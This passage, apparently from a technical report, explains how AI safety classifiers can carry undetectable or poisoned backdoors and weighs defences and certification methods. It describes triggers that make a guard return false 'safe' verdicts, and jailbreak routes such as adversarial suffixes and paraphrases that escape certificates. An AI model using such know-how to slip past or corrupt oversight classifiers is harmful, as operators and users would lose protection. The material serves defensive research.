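Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, so an inspector without the key cannot find even one input on which the two versions differ. This is true even if the inspector can read the weights, although the inspector may then be able to see the component that checks signatures. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

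The white-box result is more striking but much narrower. It applies to networks that start from random Fourier features (cosines of randomly weighted inputs) and those with a single layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. Training for both begins by drawing random weights. The supplier can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but draw those weights from a slightly different distribution that contains the backdoor. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers or complexity theorists believe is infeasible.

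This work presents the white-box result as a proof of concept and does not extend the proof to the large transformers used as guard models. An operator with the weights of a standard LLM classifier may therefore be able to detect a backdoor, but has no guarantee of doing so. An operator who can only query a hosted classifier has no efficient way to rule one out.

The odds are easiest to see in a simpler construction from the same work, where the classifier computes n bits from each input and compares them with a secret pattern. Any given input matches a randomly chosen pattern with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For a 64-bit trigger, a billion random tests would hit it with probability of about

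10⁹ / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹,

or 5 in 100 billion. At a million tests a second, it would take about 400,000 years to have an even chance of finding it.

A billion tests without a miss would show that the classifier rarely misses harmful texts drawn from the same distribution as the test texts, but not whether it would catch the texts that someone with the key would send.

These proofs show that a supplier could plant such a backdoor, not that any supplier has done so. An honest supplier's classifier could also contain a backdoor, because attackers may be able to tamper with its training data. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) contaminated 1% of the training data for a classifier based on Llama Guard 4 and made it miss up to 96% of harmful inputs when the trigger was present.

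### Why a sandbox does not help

The backdoor's trigger arrives inside a user's message, which the sandbox has to let in because the classifier must read it. The classifier then wrongly returns an ordinary "safe" verdict, which the sandbox also has to let through. This requires no network connection, file or covert channel, so the classifier can satisfy non-interference completely while the backdoor works. Limiting the verdict to one bit doesn't help either, because one bit is enough to return a false "safe".

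If the tested version of the classifier contains a backdoor, resets and hash checks will preserve it, and attestation would prove to the operator's users only that the service is running that version.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

An operator may be able to neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

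One example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results, which cancels u out. Because u is random, whoever planted the errors cannot aim them at a particular sum. The three calls together go wrong at most 45% of the time, so if the user repeats the process with new random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly correct.

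The 2024 work extends this to some machine-learning tasks. For example, if the true labels follow a nearly linear function, the defender can query the model at two random points on a line through the input and extrapolate from the outputs to estimate the input's label. Repeating this and taking the median removes the influence of a few corrupted points. The basic version can multiply ordinary errors by roughly the number of input dimensions, so the model must already be very accurate.

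The proofs hold whether or not the supplier is honest, and the defender can check the model's average accuracy with a small test. But the proofs require the correct labels to follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as a linear function or a polynomial. No such pattern is known for whether a message breaks a safety policy, so nobody knows how to replace a message with several random ones whose verdicts add up to the right verdict for the original. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence for what might become possible with real models.

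A more familiar defence is to add random noise to several copies of the input and average the classifier's outputs. The 2022 work shows that this can neutralise a backdoor, but only if the trigger changes the input less than the noise does. According to the 2024 work, a supplier can also corrupt the verdicts for everything near a chosen input, which would make the average wrong too. An operator could do something similar with text by paraphrasing each message before classifying it. This would probably break a trigger that depends on exact characters, but not one that depends on the topic.

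### Retraining the classifier

An operator with the weights can try to erase the backdoor by using its own examples to train the classifier further. In the signature construction, this may have no effect on the backdoor. The component that checks signatures gives the same output for every text without a valid signature, so changing its weights slightly does not change the classifier's errors on the operator's examples. Training therefore does not alter this component, while the rest of the classifier improves normally. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their black-box backdoors persist in this way, but leave open whether their white-box backdoors can survive further training.

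Training a new model from scratch would remove anything hidden in the supplier's weights, but the operator would be building its own classifier. A cheaper option is to have the supplier's classifier label the operator's texts and train a new model on those labels. The texts would almost certainly never contain a 64-bit trigger, so the new model would have no examples of it to learn from. It would still copy the old classifier's ordinary mistakes, and it could inherit a backdoor with a common trigger, such as a company's name.

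### Data provenance

Records of where the training data came from and who changed it can make contamination harder to carry out and easier to trace, but they protect less against the supplier itself. In the white-box construction, the data and the training procedure are exactly as agreed, so even complete and truthful records of both would show nothing wrong.

To close this gap, the supplier would have to prove that it ran the agreed procedure with properly random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could provide the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them jointly so that one honest server is enough. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. Both sides must also agree on the procedure in advance, which suits a company that rents out computing power better than one that sells its expertise in building classifiers.

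### A second classifier of separate origin

A second classifier is the most practical of these defences because it works even if nobody knows whether the first has a backdoor. Suppose the operator blocks a message if either classifier flags it, and the second misses 20% of harmful texts. A harmful message with the first classifier's trigger then gets through about 20% of the time instead of every time. Using both classifiers also blocks more harmless messages, and an attacker can still search for harmful texts that the second one misses.

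This works only if the two classifiers do not share the backdoor, so the operator should ask both suppliers which base model and training data they used.

Cunningham and colleagues found that errors were more independent between their probe and an external classifier than between two external classifiers, and that combining the probe with an external classifier stopped more attacks. This is evidence for combining different methods, but the same company built both and trained them on similar data, so the combination would not protect an operator from that company.

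The second classifier can also help the operator find the trigger. The preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who plants a backdoor only through the labels of training examples cannot hide its rule cryptographically. The attacker's training procedure has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender who has the weights and just as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attack also fails. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule either both succeeded or both stayed at chance.

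The proof does not cover a supplier who alters the weights or the random numbers, or an attacker who designs the training texts around a secret key. The defender also needs examples of triggered messages, which may be the hardest requirement to meet. An operator who runs two classifiers can look for these examples among the harmful messages that one flagged and the other confidently passed.

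## Can correct classification be proved?

No number of passed tests can rule out a backdoor or an untried attack, but a proof could, because it can cover untested inputs. Lampson named program certification as the only general technical solution to bad service, and researchers have since produced certificates for safety classifiers. A certificate is a mathematical proof that a classifier behaves as specified over a stated set or distribution of inputs. All existing certificates prove something much narrower than that the classifier's verdicts are right.

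### The specification problem

Proving that a program is correct requires a definition of "correct" that a machine can check. This is easy for a sorting program, whose output must contain the same items as its input, in sorted order. The obvious definition for a safety classifier is that it flags every text that breaks the policy, but a machine could check that only with an exact rule for which texts do. That rule would itself be a perfect classifier, and the operator could use it instead.

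Researchers have a partial solution for image classifiers. They take a labelled photo and prove that the classifier gives the same label to every image whose pixels differ from it very slightly. The label should stay the same because a change too small to see cannot turn a cat into a dog. Text has no comparable notion of a small change. Replacing one word turns "how do I build a bomb" into "how do I build a boat", while a request with every word replaced may still ask for a bomb. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, give this as a main reason nobody had formally verified a guardrail classifier before them.

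Existing certificates replace "harmful" with something a machine can check: a region around known harmful texts in the classifier's internal representations, a set of possible edits to those texts, or a labelled sample.

### Boxes around known harmful texts

Kezins and colleagues study classifiers in which a neural network first turns the text into a list of numbers x, often thousands long. The last layer then multiplies each number by a weight w and adds up the results and a constant b to get a sum z. It converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

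As with embeddings, similar texts tend to get similar lists. The researchers ran 10,000 harmful texts through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting points, with lower limit l and upper limit u for each number in the list. They then checked whether every point in the box would score above the blocking threshold.

The box contains infinitely many points, but only the lowest-scoring one matters. Each number contributes its own term to the sum, so the terms can be minimised separately. A positive weight calls for the lower limit and a negative weight for the upper one:

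z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

The sigmoid rises with z, so no point in the box can score lower than the sigmoid of z_min. The calculation is exact and takes a single pass through the list.

For an example with two numbers, let w = (1, −2) and b = 0.5, and let the box run from 0.2 to 1 in the first and from 0.1 to 0.6 in the second. The smallest terms are 0.2 and −1.2, so z_min = 0.2 − 1.2 + 0.5 = −0.5. The corresponding score is 0.38, so the box fails at a threshold of 0.5. If the second number ran only from 0.1 to 0.3, z_min would be 0.1 and the score 0.52, and the box would pass. The result therefore depends on how tightly the box fits as well as on the classifier.

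Kezins and colleagues tested three classifiers built on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They rotated the boxes to fit the points more closely and also tried several smaller boxes around clusters of points. Every configuration failed for all three classifiers.

A box also includes corners where no real text may ever fall. The researchers instead fitted bell-shaped distributions to the points and calculated the share of the modelled distribution that would score above the threshold, which they call the certified coverage. For example, if z had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, 91% of the distribution would be above z = 0, which corresponds to a score of 0.5.

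They calculated it at two thresholds. The optimal threshold best balanced the errors on a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, and the pessimistic one was the highest that caught all 100 harmful texts. The false-block rates below follow from the accuracy and recall they report for that test set.

| Classifier | Coverage, optimal threshold | False blocks | Coverage, pessimistic threshold | False blocks |
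|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 25% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 3% | 80% | 3% |
| BERT | 55% | 6% | 100% | 59% |

BERT reached full coverage only at a threshold that blocked 59 of the 100 harmless texts. For Llama, the two thresholds were the same.

### How much the failed boxes prove

Kezins and colleagues conclude that these classifiers have provable safety holes. The classifiers do miss harmful texts, but scoring the 10,000 texts used to draw the boxes would have been enough to show this. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all far below the thresholds. A single box around all the points had to fail because it contained these misses.

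The smaller boxes are harder to interpret. The clustering method leaves out isolated points, and the paper gives the lowest score for the whole set rather than for each box. A small box may have failed because the classifier misses a real message or because a corner of the box is empty. The researchers cannot turn a failing point back into text, so they cannot show that any message would produce it.

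Some boxes also contained harmless texts. GPT-2's single box had a precision of only 56% on new texts, so even a classifier that judged every text correctly would have failed on that box.

Even a box that passed would not guarantee much. The proof covers only the last layer, so it applies to any text that the earlier layers place inside the box, but does not establish which texts those are. Llama's single box contained just 23% of new harmful texts, so a proof would not have covered the other 77%. An attacker could reword a request until it fell outside the box, and a backdoor in the earlier layers could also move it outside.

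The coverage figures depend on how well the bell-shaped distributions fit. Llama caught all 100 harmful test texts but had only 80% coverage. GPT-2 was by far the worst at separating harmful from harmless texts, yet it had the highest coverage at the optimal threshold. The statistical model for Llama also left out correlations between the numbers, because estimating them would have required many more texts. The share of the 10,000 texts that actually scored above the threshold would be easier to interpret.

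The researchers trained all three classifiers themselves, the texts covered only toxicity, and the project took about four GPU-hours. The study is therefore weak evidence about commercial guards, although its method could be applied to some of them. In Llama Guard, for example, the difference between the raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe" is also a weighted sum, so the formula for z_min would work.

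### Erase-and-check

A different kind of certificate covers changes to the text itself. In 2023, researchers showed that a program could make LLMs answer harmful requests by appending about 20 apparently meaningless tokens. In response, *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, a procedure that covers every possible suffix up to a chosen length d.

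The system runs the classifier on the whole prompt, then removes tokens from the end one at a time, running the classifier again after each removal, until it has removed d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the classifier flags any of these versions.

Suppose the classifier flags a harmful request P, and an attacker sends P with a suffix of at most d tokens. One of the shortened versions is exactly P, so the system blocks the prompt whatever the suffix contains. The system's recall under such attacks is therefore at least as high as the classifier's recall on the same requests without an attack.

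The certified rate was 92% for a classifier based on Llama 2, tested on 520 harmful requests, and 100% for DistilBERT, a smaller trained classifier, tested on 120. These rates come from ordinary tests. By the 3/n rule, finding no misses in 120 requests supports only the conclusion that the miss rate is below 2.5% for requests of that kind.

Erase-and-check can defeat some backdoors, including ones that nobody could detect by inspecting the classifier. If the trigger is a suffix of at most d tokens, one of the erased versions lacks it, and the classifier classifies that version normally. This does not work if the trigger is part of the request's own wording.

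The number of classifier calls depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The table gives the maximum for a prompt of 100 tokens.

| Where the attacker can add tokens | Calls for up to 3 tokens | Calls for up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 298 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 166,751 | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

An operator could run 21 calls in parallel, but could not run the number needed to cover 20 scattered tokens. Even with the experiment's small classifier and short prompts, covering six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt on an A100 GPU. Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions that check only some of the shortened prompts, but these versions come with no guarantee.

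The extra calls also create more chances for a false block. "How do I kill a frozen process?" is harmless, but a classifier might flag "How do I kill". If each call wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts independently, 21 calls would block 19% of harmless prompts. In practice the errors overlap heavily, and the Llama 2 version blocked about 3% of harmless prompts with d = 20. But ChatGPT wrote those prompts, and real users' messages may be harder to classify.

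The guarantee also requires the attacker to start with a request that the classifier would flag on its own. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) points out that the guarantee does not apply when no shortened version of the prompt matches such a request, as with many jailbreaks that reword the request or put it in a role-play.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Later certificates also cover replaced tokens. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses randomised smoothing, which averages the classifier's scores over many randomly altered copies of a text.

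In one version, each token has a probability β of being masked. If an attacker replaces d tokens, the masks cover all of them in a share βᵈ of the copies. The classifier cannot see the attack in those copies, so the attacker can influence only the rest. If p is the average score before the attack, the average afterwards is at least

p − (1 − βᵈ).

With β = 0.1 and two replaced tokens, the masks cover both in 1% of copies. Even if the classifier had given every copy the maximum score before the attack, the guaranteed average afterwards would be only 0.01, so the system needs a very low blocking threshold. Chen and colleagues used 0.000046, which blocks a text if about 46 in a million copies look harmful. When they recalculated the results for thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, the guarantee no longer covered even one replaced token.

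Using random replacements instead of masks, they certified a GPT-4o classifier against an average of 2.02 changed tokens on 50 harmful requests. They needed only the model's outputs, not its weights, but they used a million altered copies of each request. A live service would need a similar amount of computation for harmless messages. With yes-or-no verdicts, showing at 95% confidence that a message is below the threshold would take about 65,000 copies, with none flagged.

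A guarantee that covers more token changes would not necessarily be better. The researchers estimate that changing about three well-chosen tokens is enough to remove the harmful meaning from an average request in their set. A classifier that had to flag every text within three changes of a harmful request would therefore have to flag harmless ones. The guarantee would still not cover a paraphrase that changes 15 tokens and keeps the meaning.

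In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model to judge incomplete texts. They then hide all but a random selection of the user's tokens, repeat this with many selections, and take a majority vote of the model's judgments. In their experiments on Llama-3, this reduced the success rate of one type of automated attack from 84.2% to 1.2%.

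However, their formula for the certificate looks too lenient. Suppose 51% of the selections lead to a vote for "harmful" and an attacker's changes appear in 49%. The formula would certify the verdict, but the attacker might reverse the votes in all of that 49%, leaving only 2% for "harmful". An operator who receives a certificate should have someone check the proof as well as the numbers.

Other certificates make assumptions about the attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) analyses SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in the prompt. The certificate assumes that an attack suffix rarely works once k of its characters have changed. That assumption is plausible for a fragile string found by a program, but not for a jailbreak in plain English.

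### Guaranteeing an average miss rate

An operator can also use examples labelled by people, rather than a mathematical definition of "harmful", to obtain a guarantee about error rates. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for choosing a threshold that keeps the expected error rate on the next case below a limit α. The rule works for any classifier that returns a score.

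To limit misses, the operator collects n harmful texts that had no part in training the classifier. These are the calibration set. It then counts the misses m at each possible threshold and chooses the highest threshold for which

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

For an expected miss rate of 5% and 999 calibration texts, (m + 1) / 1,000 must be at most 0.05, so m, the number of missed calibration texts, can be at most 49. The numerator includes an extra 1 because the next harmful text, whose score is unknown, is counted as a miss.

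This works because, if the 999 calibration texts and the next harmful text come from the same source, the new text is equally likely to have any rank when all 1,000 are ordered by score. With 49 misses allowed, the classifier misses the new text only if its score is among the lowest 50, which has a probability of 50 in 1,000, or 5%. This requires the texts to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, but it holds regardless of how the classifier works internally.

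The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. With any one set of 999 texts, the true miss rate will usually be between 3.7% and 6.4%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that its own rate is below 5% can allow only about 38 misses. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes learn-then-test, a method of this stricter kind, which calculates an upper confidence bound for each candidate threshold and corrects for the number of candidates.

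The guarantee applies to harmful texts as a whole. If 4% of them concern fraud and the classifier misses all of those, the overall miss rate can still be below 5%. The operator could calibrate a separate threshold for each category, but would need enough labelled texts in each. The original rule also assumes a single threshold and an error rate that moves in only one direction as the threshold increases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the theory to several settings at once and to error rates that can rise and fall.

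A classifier that scores messages at random can also get this certificate, because the rule would set a threshold that blocks about 95% of all messages, harmful and harmless. Ray's theory implies that calibration selects a point on the ROC curve but cannot improve the curve, so the operator also needs to know the false-block rate at that threshold.

The same method can limit false blocks instead. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that screen emails for phishing. With Claude Sonnet 4, the false-block rate fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, but recall also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%. The scores from hosted models took only 10 or 11 different values, which leaves few thresholds to choose from.

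### When the traffic shifts or an attacker chooses

Even if the calibration was done correctly, the guarantee no longer holds when new texts stop resembling the calibration set. Suppose the true miss rate is 5% and a new kind of harmful request appears that the classifier always misses. Once it makes up 10% of harmful traffic, the miss rate rises to 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to correct for a known shift by weighting the calibration texts. If Spanish messages made up 10% of the harmful texts in the calibration set but 30% of those in current traffic, each Spanish message would count three times as much as before, and the other texts somewhat less. This correction assumes that the new traffic differs only in its mix of texts. It cannot help with a kind of text that is missing from the calibration set, because there are no examples to weight.

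The bound proved for arbitrary shifts adds up the differences between the distribution of each calibration text and that of the new text. With 999 calibration texts and a difference of 0.001 for each, the bound rises by 99.9 percentage points and no longer rules out any miss rate. The actual miss rate may change much less.

An attacker breaks the assumption deliberately by sending only texts the classifier is likely to miss. The theory can cover an attacker if the changes they can make to a text are limited in advance. The operator then has to count a calibration text as a miss if any of those changes would get it past the classifier.

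Erase-and-check makes this practical for suffixes. If an operator calibrated the threshold on unaltered harmful requests and then applied erase-and-check with that threshold, the expected miss rate would stay at or below 5% even if an attacker added any suffix of up to d tokens to the next request. The guarantee holds only if the request without the suffix comes from the same source as the calibration set, so it would not cover a newly invented jailbreak.

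### Classifiers that return only a verdict

Many hosted classifiers do not return a score to calibrate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) solves this for general-purpose LLMs used as classifiers, with a system prompt that tells them to answer "block" or "allow". Its method rewrites the system prompt instead of adjusting a threshold.

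The simpler method generates 20 candidate prompts and tests each on labelled texts that were not used to write them. It calculates an upper confidence bound on each prompt's miss rate and discards every prompt whose bound exceeds the limit. The bounds are stricter than they would be for a single prompt, because testing 20 makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance. From the remaining prompts, the method chooses the one that lets through the largest number of harmless texts. If no prompt remains, it returns nothing.

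The second method uses the results to write better prompts. Testing repeatedly on the same texts would normally invalidate the confidence bound, because the prompts could adapt to those texts. The method prevents this by revealing only limited information about the results and stopping when further answers would weaken the guarantee.

The researchers tried both methods on prompt injection in 12 settings. The adaptive method found a certifiable prompt in all 12, and the simple method found one in eight. On separate test texts, every certified prompt stayed within its limit. But in one setting with a 10% limit on misses, the adaptive method's prompt missed 2% of attacks and blocked 42% of harmless texts. The simple method's prompt missed 6% of attacks and blocked 16% of harmless texts.

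Jawad and colleagues also gave attackers up to 100 attempts per harmful text. The adaptive method's prompt with the 10% limit let through at most 7% of the attacks, compared with 80% for a prompt optimised without a limit. They present this as a test result outside the certificate, which covers one attempt with a text from the original distribution. The prompt's high false-block rate probably explains some of its resilience.

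### What to ask of a closed supplier

How much an operator can certify depends on what the supplier lets it see and control.

| Certificate | Access required | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Box around internal representations | Last-layer weights and the numbers fed into that layer | Collecting harmful texts |
| Erase-and-check | Verdicts | Many calls per message |
| Smoothing as in Chen and colleagues | Verdicts or scores | Up to a million calls per certified text |
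| Hidden tokens, as in Cheng and colleagues | Weights, fine-tuning and control over which tokens the model reads | Training and many runs per message |
| Conformal threshold | Scores | Labelled texts |
| Certified system prompt | Verdicts and control of the system prompt | Labelled texts and a search for prompts |

A supplier can therefore keep its weights secret and still support a certified average miss rate. The operator should ask the supplier for scores with more than a dozen possible values, permission to make thousands of calibration calls, and the same verdict whenever a call is repeated. The contract should also fix the model version, because the operator has to recalibrate after every change to the classifier.

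Calibrating a hosted classifier also requires some trust in the supplier. If the supplier recognised the calibration texts and sent them to a better model, the operator would certify the miss rate of the wrong model. An operator that runs the classifier in its own sandbox avoids this risk and can calibrate on real messages that it could not send to an outside company.

If a certificate requires the weights, the operator could ask the supplier to run the verification inside an enclave, as Schnabl and colleagues proposed for tests. The operator would still need to know which harmful texts the supplier used to draw the boxes, because verification could also succeed for a box drawn around a few easy examples.
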